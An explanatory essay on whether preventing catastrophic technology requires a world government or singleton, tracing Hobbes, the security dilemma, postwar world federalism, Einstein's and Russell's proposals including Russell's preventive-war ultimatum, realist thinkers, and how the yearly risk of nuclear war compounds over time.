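# Does stopping dangerous technology require a world government or a singleton?

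## The argument from dangerous technology to a single world authority

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines world government as the idea of all humankind united under one common political authority. Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that when two rulers of equal rank quarrel, only a third with authority over both can settle the matter, so lasting peace needs one monarch for the whole world. The atomic bombings of 1945 provided a more urgent reason for world government. If a few states can build something capable of ending civilization, perhaps no arrangement among separate states is safe enough, and an authority over all of them is needed. The same reasoning applies to any technology with which one state could bring disaster on everyone.

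The argument starts from two features of the present world, sovereignty and anarchy. Sovereignty is supreme legal authority, backed by force, over a population and a territory. Each state claims this authority within its borders and recognizes no superior outside them. Scholars of international relations call the resulting condition anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above states. Under anarchy, states still trade, sign treaties and follow many common rules, but no agency can compel a state that refuses to comply.

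The argument then runs as follows.

1. Some technology would be catastrophic if even one state, or a few, built or used it.
2. Under anarchy, states have incentives to build or use it.
3. Promises between sovereign states are unreliable unless someone enforces them.
4. Enforcement against a great power (a state so strong that others cannot coerce it without risking a major war) needs a power superior to every state.
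5. Such a power is a world government or a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

It follows that preventing the catastrophe requires a world government or a singleton.

Campbell Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* applies a short version of the argument to nuclear weapons. Several states hold thermonuclear weapons, and no authority can stop them from using them. Anarchy is standardly defined as a condition in which major war is possible, so the argument concludes that anarchy and these arsenals together point to an eventual nuclear war. Getting from "possible" to "eventual" requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. If the chance of war is a constant 1 percent each year, the total chance is about 63 percent over a century and approaches certainty after that. If the yearly chance keeps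 shrinking, the total may never come close to certainty, and many opponents of world government are in effect betting that the yearly chance can shrink.

Premise 4 is also ambiguous. "Superior to every state" may mean stronger than any single state or standing above all of them together. A coalition of all the other states could be stronger than the offender without being a government. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre relied on such a coalition in 1713, when he proposed that the princes of Europe arm jointly, and at common expense, against any member that defied their congress. But numbers help less against a nuclear-armed offender, which can devastate its opponents however many there are. A world government would face the same difficulty if it tried to disarm a nuclear state by force, which is why Craig wants the authority to hold all the weapons before any dispute begins.

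### Hobbes and the domestic analogy

Premises 2 and 3 go back to Thomas Hobbes, who asked in *Leviathan* (1651) how people would live without a government. He argued that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies, so nobody is safe. Some people attack for gain and some for reputation, but distrust alone is enough to cause conflict, because the most reasonable way to protect oneself from a neighbor who might attack is to overpower him first. Hobbes called this condition a war of every man against every man, meaning a constant readiness to fight that can last for long periods without a battle.

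Agreements alone do not solve the problem. Hobbes argued that when two parties promise to act later and neither has yet done so, any reasonable suspicion voids the promise, because whoever acts first is at the other's mercy. A common power that can punish whoever breaks the promise removes that suspicion and makes the promise binding, so the remedy is a sovereign whom everyone obeys.

The domestic analogy extends this reasoning to states, holding that if individuals need a sovereign to escape the war of all against all, so do countries. Hobbes did not draw that conclusion. He granted that sovereigns live in "the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbors. But by arming against one another they protect their subjects' work, so their rivalry does not cause the misery that individuals suffer without a sovereign. He also thought leagues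 between states were lawful, and profitable for as long as they last. And he thought people have reasons to keep promises besides fear of a sovereign. Once the other side has performed, a person who cheats shows that he cannot be trusted, and no confederation will knowingly admit him.

Nuclear weapons challenge the exception Hobbes made for states. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Alexander Wendt (2003) borrows the political scientist Daniel Deudney's image of states that once resembled billiard balls and now resemble eggs. A state whose cities an enemy can destroy in an hour no longer protects its subjects as Hobbes supposed, and it is nearly as vulnerable as a person. Wendt did not think this was enough to sustain the analogy between states and individuals, and he cited two objections from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. First, a nuclear attacker must expect to be destroyed in retaliation,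 so states that are not suicidal may prefer a tense stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as both superpowers did in the Cold War. Second, Hobbes explains why people should obey an existing government, but not how parties who distrust one another could create one. Only the first objection counts against the claim that a world authority is necessary. The second shows at most that such an authority may be unattainable, even if it is necessary.

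### The security dilemma

States distrust each other much as persons do in Hobbes's account. John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that belong to no higher unity seek power in order to be safe, their power frightens others, and the others prepare for the worst. This can happen even if none of them wants conquest. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gave the standard definition, which is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also seize German trade and colonies, whatever the British government intended. The problem gets worse over time because a government that sincerely wants peace cannot bind its successors.

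Jervis analyzed the dilemma with two simple games in which each of two states either holds back or arms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each state would most like to arm while the other holds back, and if the game is played only once, arming is the only rational choice. The Stag Hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who will catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. In this game, each state's first choice is for both to hold back, but it will still arm if it doesn't trust the other to hold back.

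How much doubt it takes depends on the stakes. Write *R* for the value a state places on mutual restraint, *T* for arming alone, *P* for both sides arming and *S* for holding back while the other arms. In the Stag Hunt, a state that gives probability *p* to the other's restraint does better by holding back only if

*p* > (*P* − *S*) / [(*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)].

With values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for *R*, *T*, *P* and *S*, the threshold is 50 percent. If being the only one to disarm is a disaster, say with *S* = −97, the threshold rises to 99 percent. By Craig's account, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff held in 1946 that even a "99% guarantee" against cheating on atomic disarmament would not be good enough.

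The same formula gives a less gloomy result when mutual arming is about as disastrous as being cheated. With *P* at −96, the threshold falls back to one half. Jervis made the same point in words, arguing that cooperation is easiest when a state loses little by being cheated and a great deal if the agreement collapses. Premises 1 and 2 are therefore in some tension. A technology that gives its owner a decisive advantage over a rival is very hard to renounce, but states have much less reason to build one that would ruin its owner along with everyone else, provided that their leaders believe it would. Leaders may well disagree. When American officials argued over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that coming second meant near-certain catastrophe.

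### What counts as a world state

"World government" covers any political authority with binding power over all states, whatever its scope or form. A world state is something more demanding. Craig takes his definition from Wendt, who adapted the sociologist Max Weber's account of the ordinary state and gave it four features:

- a monopoly of force, so that those who control organized violence cannot decide on its use independently of one another;
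- legitimacy, meaning that those subject to this power regard it as rightful;
- sovereignty, the exclusive right to enforce the law;
- the capacity to act as a single agent, which no mere collection of governments has.

Craig's own argument rests almost entirely on a world government's monopoly of war-making weapons. He argues that a world government without this monopoly could not make a nuclear power obey its laws, and that the attempt might lead to the war it was meant to prevent.

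Wendt defines a world state loosely. It could leave culture, economic life and local politics to its members. It would not need a single leader with final authority, or a single army, as long as some structure could command national armies to respond collectively. He thought a completed European Union would qualify if it were extended to the whole world. Objections to a centralized world state, modeled on a country like France, therefore apply to only one of several possible designs.

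*Realist Rationale for World Government* (Kielm, 2022) explains that world federalists propose a federation, in which states cede some powers to a central authority and keep the rest. In a confederation, the members remain sovereign and may leave. Older writers used these terms differently. Kant's "pacific federation" of free states would now be called a confederation, because it was to have no power like that of a state. The right to leave matters a great deal for dangerous technology, since a member could lawfully withdraw and start building it. Removing that right helps only if someone can hold members to the agreement, which is again the problem of premise 4.

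### Necessary, sufficient, inevitable, desirable

People arguing about world government often fail to distinguish between four claims. The five premises, if true, show only that a single authority is *necessary* to prevent the catastrophe.

Even a world authority might not be *sufficient* to stop dangerous technology. It might overlook a hidden workshop, or break apart in a civil war fought with the weapons it had collected. Kant similarly wrote that laws lose their force as a government's reach grows, and that a despotism over the whole earth would eventually collapse into anarchy.

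Wendt argues that a world state is *inevitable*. He offers this as an explanation of where the international system is heading and does not claim that the outcome is good. Whether a world state is inevitable is a separate question from whether it is necessary, since one might form for reasons unrelated to weapons, or might never form even if it were needed.

Whether a single world authority would be *desirable* depends on its other effects and on how it came about. Rousseau found Saint-Pierre's league of princes perfectly rational but doubted whether to hope for it or dread it. He thought only a revolution could establish it, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the league would prevent for ages. For similar reasons, someone may accept all five premises and still conclude that the risk remaining without a world authority is a lesser evil than establishing one.

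### Preventing use, possession and development

Premise 1 speaks of building and using in the same breath, but the work of enforcement differs a good deal between them.

Making *use* suicidal or slow may be enough to prevent it. Threats of retaliation do this without inspectors crossing a border, and rules requiring several officials to agree before a launch might too. Deudney proposes such rules, among other measures, in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*.

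Preventing *possession* requires knowing what exists and where. Nuclear weapons are in some respects a favorable case. Every nuclear bomb needs fissile uranium or plutonium, which gives off detectable radiation, and Deudney estimates that the world's entire stock would roughly fill a high school gymnasium. But Craig emphasizes that finished weapons are easy to hide and that even a few are decisive. Both are right, because an inventory of material can constrain new production far better than it can prove that no government kept back a dozen warheads.

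Preventing *development* requires controls at an earlier stage, on testing and research. Deudney counts test bans among the most effective arms control measures so far, because they hinder new weapons before anyone deploys them. He would add the physicist Niels Bohr's idea of "open labs", in which states would open their weapons research to one another. This is the most intrusive kind of control, and it can never be complete, because inspectors cannot remove knowledge that scientists already have.

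A scheme may forbid one of these and permit another. Deudney favors a "recessed" deterrent, in which states dismantle their weapons but keep guarded, mutually monitored facilities for rebuilding them. A state that decided to use a weapon would then need more time to obtain one. The case for a single authority is weakest where catastrophe requires deliberate use, because deterrence is then an alternative to government, and strongest where development alone could cause the catastrophe, since retaliation would come too late.

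### Repair, reform and revolution

Deudney sorts answers to the nuclear problem into three schools. He belongs to one of them, and his labels favor it slightly, but the division is useful because each school rejects a different premise of the argument.

The *repair* school regards nuclear weapons as one more military innovation, which states should meet with better strategy and weapons. Its members doubt premise 1, or at least doubt that the danger is of a new kind. They consider deep disarmament unworkable and a step toward oppressive world government.

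*Reformers* accept that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. They rely on deterrence to prevent it, and on diplomacy and arms control to keep deterrence stable, while leaving sovereignty and anarchy in place. They reject premise 4 because they believe that fear of the consequences can restrain a great power even when no authority stands above it. Many scholars call the adoption of deterrence "the nuclear revolution", but Deudney considers it a moderate reform and thinks the label is misplaced.

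The *revolution* school holds that survival requires a fundamental change in world political order, a view Deudney calls nuclear one-worldism. Its members agree that anarchy and nuclear weapons cannot safely coexist, but they disagree about what should replace anarchy. Craig accepts the whole argument and wants a world state. Deudney rejects premise 5. He fears a world state would become a despotism nobody could check, and he instead proposes what he calls negarchy, an order in which states restrain one another through shared institutions with no ruler above them.

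## World federalism after Hiroshima: Einstein, Russell and their critics

Nuclear one-worldism was strongest before the large arsenals existed. Deudney finds that it dominated debate about the bomb from about 1945 to 1960, partly because many people expected an atomic war within a few years unless the political order changed. The best-known one-worlders of the 1940s were the world federalists, who wanted states above all to cede control of their armed forces.

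The world federalists' most popular book, *The Anatomy of Peace* by the Hungarian-born journalist and publisher Emery Reves, appeared in June 1945, two months before Hiroshima, so its argument did not depend on the bomb. Reves argued that war occurs wherever social units of equal sovereignty come into contact with no law above them. Clans, cities and feudal lords had fought one another until a higher authority took over their right to make war, and he thought nations were now in the same position. He believed treaties and leagues could not help because they left that right with their members, and he saw the same defect in the new United Nations. The historical pattern is less regular than he claimed. His argument requires sovereignty to make war certain, but it only makes war possible. The United States and Canada have lived side by side for generations without fighting, while the American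 Civil War broke out under a common government.

### Einstein's world government

Albert Einstein recommended Reves's book in an *Atlantic Monthly* article in the autumn of 1945. The broadcaster Raymond Swing ghost-wrote the article, according to Time's *Einstein on Politics*. In the article, which a newspaper reprinted as *Control of Atomic Bomb*, Einstein held that atomic energy had only made an old problem more urgent, since war was sure to come as long as great powers remained sovereign. He expected civilization to survive an atomic war. Perhaps two-thirds of humanity would die, but enough thinking people and books would remain to rebuild. Two years later he wrote that little civilization would survive another war. In both years he wanted world government as a remedy for war in general, and control of the bomb would follow from it. His case therefore depends, like Reves's, on the claim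 that sovereign great powers must eventually fight.

Einstein wanted the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to found the new government and commit all their military strength to it. He proposed that the Russians write the first draft of the constitution, because they already distrusted the other two. One negotiator from each country would then settle the text, since he thought six or seven negotiators would probably fail. Smaller nations could join or stay out. He wanted Washington to announce at once that it would give the secret of the bomb to this government, but not to the United Nations or Moscow. The theologian Niebuhr (1945) had already pointed out in *The Atomic Issue* that the scientific principles were well known, so there was little secret to hand over. Einstein also expected the American lead to be short. His offer makes more sense as a gesture of good faith than as a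 way of controlling the technology.

The world government Einstein proposed in 1945 would control all military matters and could intervene in any country where a minority oppressed the majority and so created the kind of instability that leads to war. He named Argentina and Spain as examples. He conceded that a minority also ruled the Soviet Union, but said that conditions there did not threaten world peace. Stalin would hardly have joined without this exemption, but it held weak states to a rule that did not apply to a founding member.

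By November 1947, Einstein favoured a narrower design. In *Atomic War or Peace* (Einstein 1947), he wanted to restrict the world government's authority to security, though he thought experience might show a need for some economic powers. Members would pool all their armed forces and keep only local police. Troops would serve away from their home regions, as Austro-Hungarian regiments had, so that local loyalties would not divide them. Citizens would elect delegates by secret ballot to represent them rather than their governments. No member could secede, and Einstein admitted that this created a risk of civil war. He also feared that a world government might become a tyranny, though less than he feared another war.

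### Minimal and maximal federalism

Federalists disagreed about how much else a world government should do. Minimal federalists wanted it only to hold a monopoly on major weapons, with the inspectors and courts that required. Einstein was close to this position by 1947, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell held it firmly. Blitz (2000), in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, describes a 1947 article in which Russell limited the world government to stopping aggression, which he defined as any act of war it had not sanctioned. Such a government would be minimal only in the range of subjects it covered, since a monopoly on major weapons is already the core of a world state.

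The fullest statement of maximal federalism was the preliminary draft of a world constitution published in 1948 by the Committee to Frame a World Constitution, chaired by Robert Hutchins, who led the University of Chicago. Voters would choose one delegate for every million people. The delegates, grouped into nine regions, would elect a president and a legislative council of 99. The proposed "Federal Republic of the World" could levy taxes and regulate trade and migration, and the draft declared earth, water, air and energy the common property of the human race.

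The Chicago committee believed that peace and justice were inseparable. A government that only policed weapons would protect the existing distribution of wealth, so poor and colonized peoples would have little reason to think it legitimate. Minimalists answered that every power added to a world government gave strong states another reason to reject it. Both sides had a point, because the powers most likely to win over the poor were the ones the rich were least likely to give up. Stopping a dangerous technology strictly requires only the powers that minimalists accepted, although inspecting every relevant factory and laboratory would already involve the government heavily in economic life.

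The most detailed minimal design came later, in *World Peace through World Law* (1958), where the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn rewrote the United Nations Charter article by article. After an arms census and a halt to further buildup, every nation would cut its forces and weapons by a tenth each year for ten years, with inspectors checking the cuts. Nations would then have only lightly armed police, and the world's only military force would be a United Nations Peace Force of 200,000 to 600,000 professional volunteers, with a reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million. No nation could supply more than 3 percent of the force. The veto would disappear, and votes in the General Assembly would depend roughly on population, from 30 for each of the four largest countries (China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States) to one for the smallest.

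With equal percentage cuts, no rival has to disarm first. Clark and Sohn knew that such cuts do not solve the problem of hidden warheads. Their Peace Force would have no nuclear weapons of its own, but it could obtain some from a separate United Nations agency if a state used such a weapon or was about to. Even this careful plan would therefore have the world authority keep nuclear weapons in reserve. The plan also could not begin without the consent of the great powers, and each would be agreeing to a system in which the others could outvote it.

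### Proceeding without the Soviet Union

By 1947 the Soviet Union had made clear that it would not join any world government. Einstein proposed inviting it anyway and going ahead without it if it refused. He saw "great peril" in this and attached conditions. The partial government would have to keep no military secrets, let Soviet observers attend every session, impose no penalties on states that stayed out, and welcome the Russians whenever they changed their minds. He hoped they would join once they saw that they could not prevent it and that it made them safer.

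In late 1947, four leading Soviet scientists, including Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, attacked Einstein's support for world government in an open letter. They argued that capitalist monopolies needed foreign markets and that a world government would be a cover for their domination. Einstein was a socialist and granted in his reply, published early the next year, that capitalism had serious faults, but he thought it a mistake to blame it for every social and political evil. He had already written in *Atomic War or Peace* that East and West would probably go on competing for power even if every Western country turned socialist, as long as each kept its sovereignty.

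The scientists also defended sovereignty. They argued that Soviet citizens had fought foreign armies to keep their independence and colonial peoples were still struggling to win theirs, yet Einstein was asking both to give it up. He replied that he understood this history, but that unlimited sovereignty meant each country reserved the right to go to war. He found it odd that critics so passionately opposed to anarchy in economic life would defend it with equal passion between states.

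They objected to world elections on the grounds that money and the press decided elections in capitalist countries, so delegates chosen there would not represent the people. Einstein's proposal for a secret ballot was also a problem for Moscow because a one-party state could hardly have held a free vote without changing its own system. Finally, they warned that a federation formed without the Soviet Union would in practice be an alliance against it, and recommended that the two systems cooperate as they stood. Einstein did not believe that cooperation could last while each side kept its own arms.

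Einstein had the stronger argument about sovereignty, but the warning about an alliance was hard to answer. A union of most of the world's military powers would have created a security dilemma on a larger scale, and it would have had no way to stop the Soviet bomb program. Einstein assumed in the same article that the Russians would soon have their own bomb, and they tested one in August 1949.

### Russell's ultimatum

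Russell shared Einstein's goal, for reasons that predated the bomb. Anta's *Bertrand Russell* traces to 1916 his argument that absolute sovereignty leaves states in Hobbes's war of all against all. Russell was writing his first article on atomic weapons when he learned of the bombing of Nagasaki. That article, *The Atomic Bomb* (Russell, 1945), called for an international authority with the sole power to make such bombs, control of all uranium and enough troops to guard both. Russell then dismissed the idea as Utopian, because neither America nor Russia would pool its weapons. He thought it less Utopian, though also less desirable, for the United States to use its temporary superiority to disarm every country unwilling to enter a close military alliance with it. He wrote that this might require one or two wars, but that they would be short. He feared that Washington had too much respect for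 international justice to try.

Over the next three years, Russell recommended something like this himself. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, reviews the record and distinguishes three positions. The first is an unconditional call for war on the Soviet Union. The second is a call for war unless the Soviets accept international control, made in the belief that they probably will. The third, the harshest conditional version, makes the same demand in the belief that they probably will not.

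Russell stated the unconditional case for war once, in a private letter of September 1945. He wrote that only an American war on Russia within two years, leading to a world empire based on the bomb, could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. In public he took a milder, conditional position. He wrote in an article of October 1945 that war would be justified if the Soviet Union refused to join a world confederation after time for reflection, and added: "A casus belli would not be difficult to find." In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a Western alliance should invite Russia to join on the alliance's terms and threaten war if it refused. He said he was inclined to think Russia would give way.

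Russell became less confident that the threat of war would make the Soviets yield after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia in 1948. In March he still favored the threat but offered no opinion on whether it would work. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist, that communism "must be wiped out" and that he did not expect the Russians to yield without war. In a talk at Westminster School in London that November, he recommended making the West so strong that the Soviets would see they could not win. When someone asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war, he replied that there were three alternatives if Soviet aggression continued: war before the Soviets had the bomb, war afterward, or submission. He considered submission unthinkable and thought the choice between the other two was clear. Newspapers reported this as a call for immediate war, which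 he denied.

Russell's later accounts are inconsistent. In 1951 he admitted that he had once hoped threats would induce the Russians to accept the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille then published the 1948 letter. When a BBC interviewer asked in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, Russell said that it was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it. He added that nobody can make threats without being prepared to have his bluff called. Later that spring he wrote that when he issued the 1953 denial, he had completely forgotten ever favoring such threats. His autobiography mentions only two occasions on which he made the proposal, both in 1948, although he had been making it in print since 1945.

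Historians disagree about how to interpret this. Russell's biographer Ronald Clark thought he was trying to hide an embarrassing episode, and a later biographer, Ray Monk, agreed. Perkins considers the early denials roughly accurate, because Russell denied only that he had urged war without conditions. He attributes Russell's later confusion to poor memory and embarrassment over the Marseille letter. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, goes further and argues that threatening war conditionally, in order to prevent it, should not be called advocating preventive war. He contrasts Russell with the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union immediately and named no condition that would have spared it. Perkins replied that he did not much care about the label as long as everyone agreed on what Russell had proposed, which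 he and Blitz do.

Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, considers these distinctions morally irrelevant. A man who resolves to kill the next person he meets who is dressed in a certain way is no less wicked because he thinks he is unlikely to meet one. Lackey argues that Russell's threats would have been either bluffs, which would not have worked, or commitments to mass killing. Russell's remark about having one's bluff called suggests that he meant them as commitments. So the fairest description is that Russell repeatedly and publicly recommended an ultimatum, until 1948 expected it to succeed, and accepted war if it failed.

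Whether the ultimatum was at least prudent is a separate matter, and it depends on four quantities. Let *q* be the chance that the threat leads to war while only America has the bomb, and *E* the cost of that early war. Let *p* be the chance that, without the threat, the two sides fight later with atomic weapons on both sides, and *L* the cost of that war. The threat has the lower expected cost if

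*qE* < *pL*.

Until 1948 Russell thought *q* was small. In the Marseille letter he thought it was large and expected the early war to leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries", yet he still favored the policy. These views are consistent only if he thought the later war was nearly certain and far worse. Perkins observes that Russell underestimated the chance of peaceful coexistence, which would make *p* much smaller than Russell assumed. The Cold War ended without such a war, which is evidence against near certainty but doesn't show that *p* was low, because the superpowers may have been lucky. Perkins also accepts Lackey's point that Russell was wrong about how easily the United States could have won in 1945.

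Einstein and Russell argued about the policy by letter in November 1947. Einstein offered to have his committee of atomic scientists reprint one of Russell's articles if Russell revised it. He complained that the American control plan made immediate demands on the Soviets while letting Washington decide when to hand over its own bombs. He also warned that accusing Moscow of planning aggression would encourage people who already wanted a preventive war. He had some reason to worry, since on the day Russell replied, the broadcaster Holles (1947) reported that talk of such a war was spreading among Americans. Russell refused to make the changes. He wrote that the only hope of peace lay "in frightening Russia", and he did not want to repeat his mistake of supporting appeasement before 1939.

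Blitz thinks Einstein's approach would have failed because states had accepted the League of Nations and the United Nations only in the aftermath of world wars, and they had no comparable motive to join a voluntary federation. But he faults Russell for ignoring the diplomat George Kennan, who warned in 1947 that tactless threats could leave the Soviet government unable to yield even when yielding was sensible. If Kennan was right, the threat itself would have raised *q*.

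James Burnham, an American philosopher and former Trotskyist, drew a more openly imperial conclusion. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), he agreed that atomic weapons had to be under a single authority, but he thought a world government by consent was unattainable. He argued that only the United States or the Soviet Union could establish such control, so the alternative to a communist world empire was an American one, which would not have to annex every country as long as it could decide the important questions everywhere. Russell, at least in public, wanted a confederation that the Soviet Union could join with its social system intact. How much the two proposals differed in practice would have depended on Soviet consent, since a confederation that Moscow joined only after losing an atomic war would have been very close to Burnham's empire.

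### The movement's rise and collapse

World government had respectable support in the United States just after the war. In October 1945, Einstein, Senator J. William Fulbright, the Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts and the novelist Thomas Mann signed an appeal for a "Federal Constitution of the World", according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. In an August 1946 Gallup poll, some 54 percent of Americans said the United Nations should become a world government with power to control the armed forces of all nations, including the United States, while 24 percent said it should not. Several federalist groups merged in 1947 to form the United World Federalists, which had nearly 50,000 members at its height in 1949. That June, members of the House of Representatives introduced a resolution to make developing the United Nations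 into a world federation with limited powers a fundamental aim of American foreign policy. The resolution eventually had 111 sponsors in the House, and 21 senators sponsored a companion version, but Congress never adopted it.

These figures measure different things. Agreeing with a pollster required no commitment, and the federalists had about one member for every three thousand Americans. The resolution set no date and transferred no powers, so a legislator could support it without deciding whether the United States should ever give its bombs to an international force.

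Support fell quickly after 1949. Historians such as Lawrence Wittner, in *One World or None* (1993), mostly blame the Cold War. The Soviet bomb ended any hope of a settlement while one side held a monopoly, and the Korean War, which began in June 1950, made a common government with Moscow seem absurd to most Americans. Anticommunists meanwhile attacked federalists as disloyal, and several state legislatures withdrew resolutions supporting world federation. Federalism also declined in Western Europe, where there was less of this pressure, so the international conflict probably mattered more than the domestic attacks. The quarrel between minimalists and maximalists had also divided the movement, but a united one probably would not have changed Stalin's mind. Russell's standing on the left suffered too. Bone records that in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to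 condemn his statements on preventive war. When Clark and Sohn published their plan in 1958, there was no longer a mass movement to campaign for it.

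## A world monopoly of force: the case that nothing less will do, and that it cannot be built

As federalism lost its public following, some of its sternest critics were moving toward its conclusion. These critics were realists, who explain international politics mainly by states' competition for power and security. In the 1940s they had dismissed the federalists for expecting a constitution to abolish that competition. Craig (2008), in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, describes how two of the most eminent realists, Hans Morgenthau and Reinhold Niebuhr, concluded around 1960 that thermonuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, though neither could say how to create one.

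### The argument from hidden weapons

The realist case starts from Craig's point that warheads are easy to hide and even a few are decisive. Two rivals who agree to disarm will therefore each want something close to proof that the other has disarmed before giving up their own last weapons, and inspectors cannot supply it. Inspectors who accounted for 99 percent of an arsenal of 4,000 warheads would still miss forty. Even if they caught a violator, they could not stop it. Only a body that holds all such weapons, and has enough force to prevent anyone from making more, could reassure every state. Morgenthau told a Senate subcommittee in 1957 that effective general disarmament was "tantamount to the establishment of a world government".

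This reasoning has a gap. A world state's inspectors would find hidden warheads no more easily than anyone else's, so a monopoly of force cannot prove that none exist either. It can, however, make them less useful. A dozen bombs would be decisive against a disarmed world, but much less so against an authority that had hundreds. The argument survives in this form, but the authority would then be keeping order partly by threatening nuclear retaliation, as states do now. The advantage over anarchy would be that a cheat faced one far stronger opponent instead of several nervous rivals of roughly equal strength.

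Craig uses the European Union to show why looser forms of governance would not be enough. Its members peacefully gave up a good deal of sovereignty, but they kept control of their defense, so the Union could not stop Britain from joining the invasion of Iraq in 2003. A similar arrangement for the whole world would leave every nuclear power free to use its weapons.

### Morgenthau and Herz in the thermonuclear age

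Morgenthau's textbook *Politics Among Nations* (1948) already contained both halves of the later dilemma. Kielm quotes its claim that there can be no permanent peace "without a state coextensive with the confines of the political world". But Morgenthau did not believe such a state could be founded on consent. John Stuart Mill had asked whether a people would accept a government, do what was necessary to keep it standing, and do what it required of them, and Morgenthau thought the peoples of the world would fail on all three counts. He also warned at the time that a world state might be a "totalitarian monster".

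During the 1950s he became much more worried about the alternative. Realists had always regarded war as a state's last resort, but Nøhr writes that the prospect of all-out nuclear war undermined this view for both Morgenthau and Niebuhr. Morgenthau came to call the idea of a nation fighting for its survival in such a war "absurd", since nobody would survive it. After a brief interest in limited nuclear war, he wrote in the early 1960s that the danger suggested "the abolition of international relations itself", with all nations merging into one state that held a monopoly of the most destructive weapons.

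Craig treats this as the reversal of a categorical rejection, but the 1948 textbook suggests a smaller change. Morgenthau had long thought a world state necessary for permanent peace, and he now thought permanent peace necessary for survival. According to the review essay *Echoes of a Forgotten Past*, James Speer complained in 1965 that only "theoretical confusion" could explain how Morgenthau called a world state ultimately necessary while denying that it could peacefully settle the conflict between the superpowers. But a world state could be both necessary and unattainable. Rösch reads it as an aim that guided Morgenthau's work even though he knew it was out of reach for the foreseeable future.

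John Herz, who had named the security dilemma, reached a similar position by a different argument. In *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959), he argued that territorial states had owed their authority to a "hard shell" of frontiers and fortresses that let them protect their people. Bombers and missiles could fly over the shell, so states could no longer provide the protection that justified them. Herz expected the security dilemma to keep states from surrendering their arms, so he did not demand an immediate world government. He proposed a holding operation to make the nuclear stand-off safer, during which governments might come to see the survival of humanity as one of their own interests. In 1968 he conceded that he had announced the decline of the territorial state too early.

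Craig revived the argument after the Cold War. He adds that earlier generations reformed world politics after great wars, but the few survivors of a nuclear war would learn the lesson too late. He also argues that a world state cannot be a disguised American project, since Russia and China would refuse to join, and he rejects Deudney's less hierarchical design largely for this reason. The nuclear powers would have to compromise on an authority that none of them controlled. Craig thought American predominance offered an opportunity to build one. That opportunity has shrunk because the United States now faces two near-peer adversaries, as Lewis-Jones (2025) observes in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*. This makes American domination less of a worry, but it also leaves nobody well placed to organize the project.

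### Does anarchy with nuclear weapons lead to eventual war?

All of these writers assume that deterrence will fail sooner or later. Craig quotes the novelist Martin Amis, who wrote that deterrence would have to last until the death of the sun. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, says the question is "not whether, but when", because anything with some chance of happening in each period will almost certainly happen over enough periods.

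This is true only if the yearly risk does not fall fast enough. Write *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on for the risk of nuclear war in each successive year, given that none has happened yet. The chance of never having such a war is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃) × …

As long as no single year makes war certain, this product stays above zero if the sum of the yearly risks is finite, and shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) worked through the main cases in *The Probability of Nuclear War*. If the risk falls by the same proportion every year, war never becomes certain, however high the risk was at the start. If the risk does not fall, war eventually becomes certain. The same is true if the reductions shrink at a constant rate, because the risk then levels off above zero. The physicist Richard Garwin, quoted in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war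 inevitable?*, gave a hopeful example in which the risk is 1 percent this year and falls by a fifth each year. The total risk for all time is then only about 5 percent.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of a century without one | Chance of never having one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent every year | 37 percent | zero |
| 1 percent at first, with cuts that fade (20 percent, then 16, then 12.8 and so on) | 69 percent | zero |
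| 1 percent a year for a decade, then half as much in each new decade | 82 percent | 82 percent |
| 1 percent at first, with a cut of 20 percent every year | 95 percent | 95 percent |

The starting level of risk matters as well as the trend, because it determines how soon a nuclear war becomes likely. If the risk is a constant 1 percent a year, the chance that a war has happened reaches one half after 69 years. If it is one in a million a year, that takes almost 700,000 years, and by then humanity will have had many chances to change its politics or its weapons.

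Several researchers have estimated the annual risk of nuclear war. Hellman, a Stanford engineer, puts the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at around 1 percent a year, within a range of roughly 0.3 to 3 percent. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combined historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts, and estimated the risk at about 1.1 percent a year for any nuclear war and 0.38 percent for one between those two countries. Lundgren considered three routes to war (a crisis, a false alarm or other accident, and a conventional war that escalates) and found that the chance of nuclear war over 66 years had been above 50 percent, or slightly more than 1 percent a year. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all rely on the same few crises and on judgments of how close each came to war.

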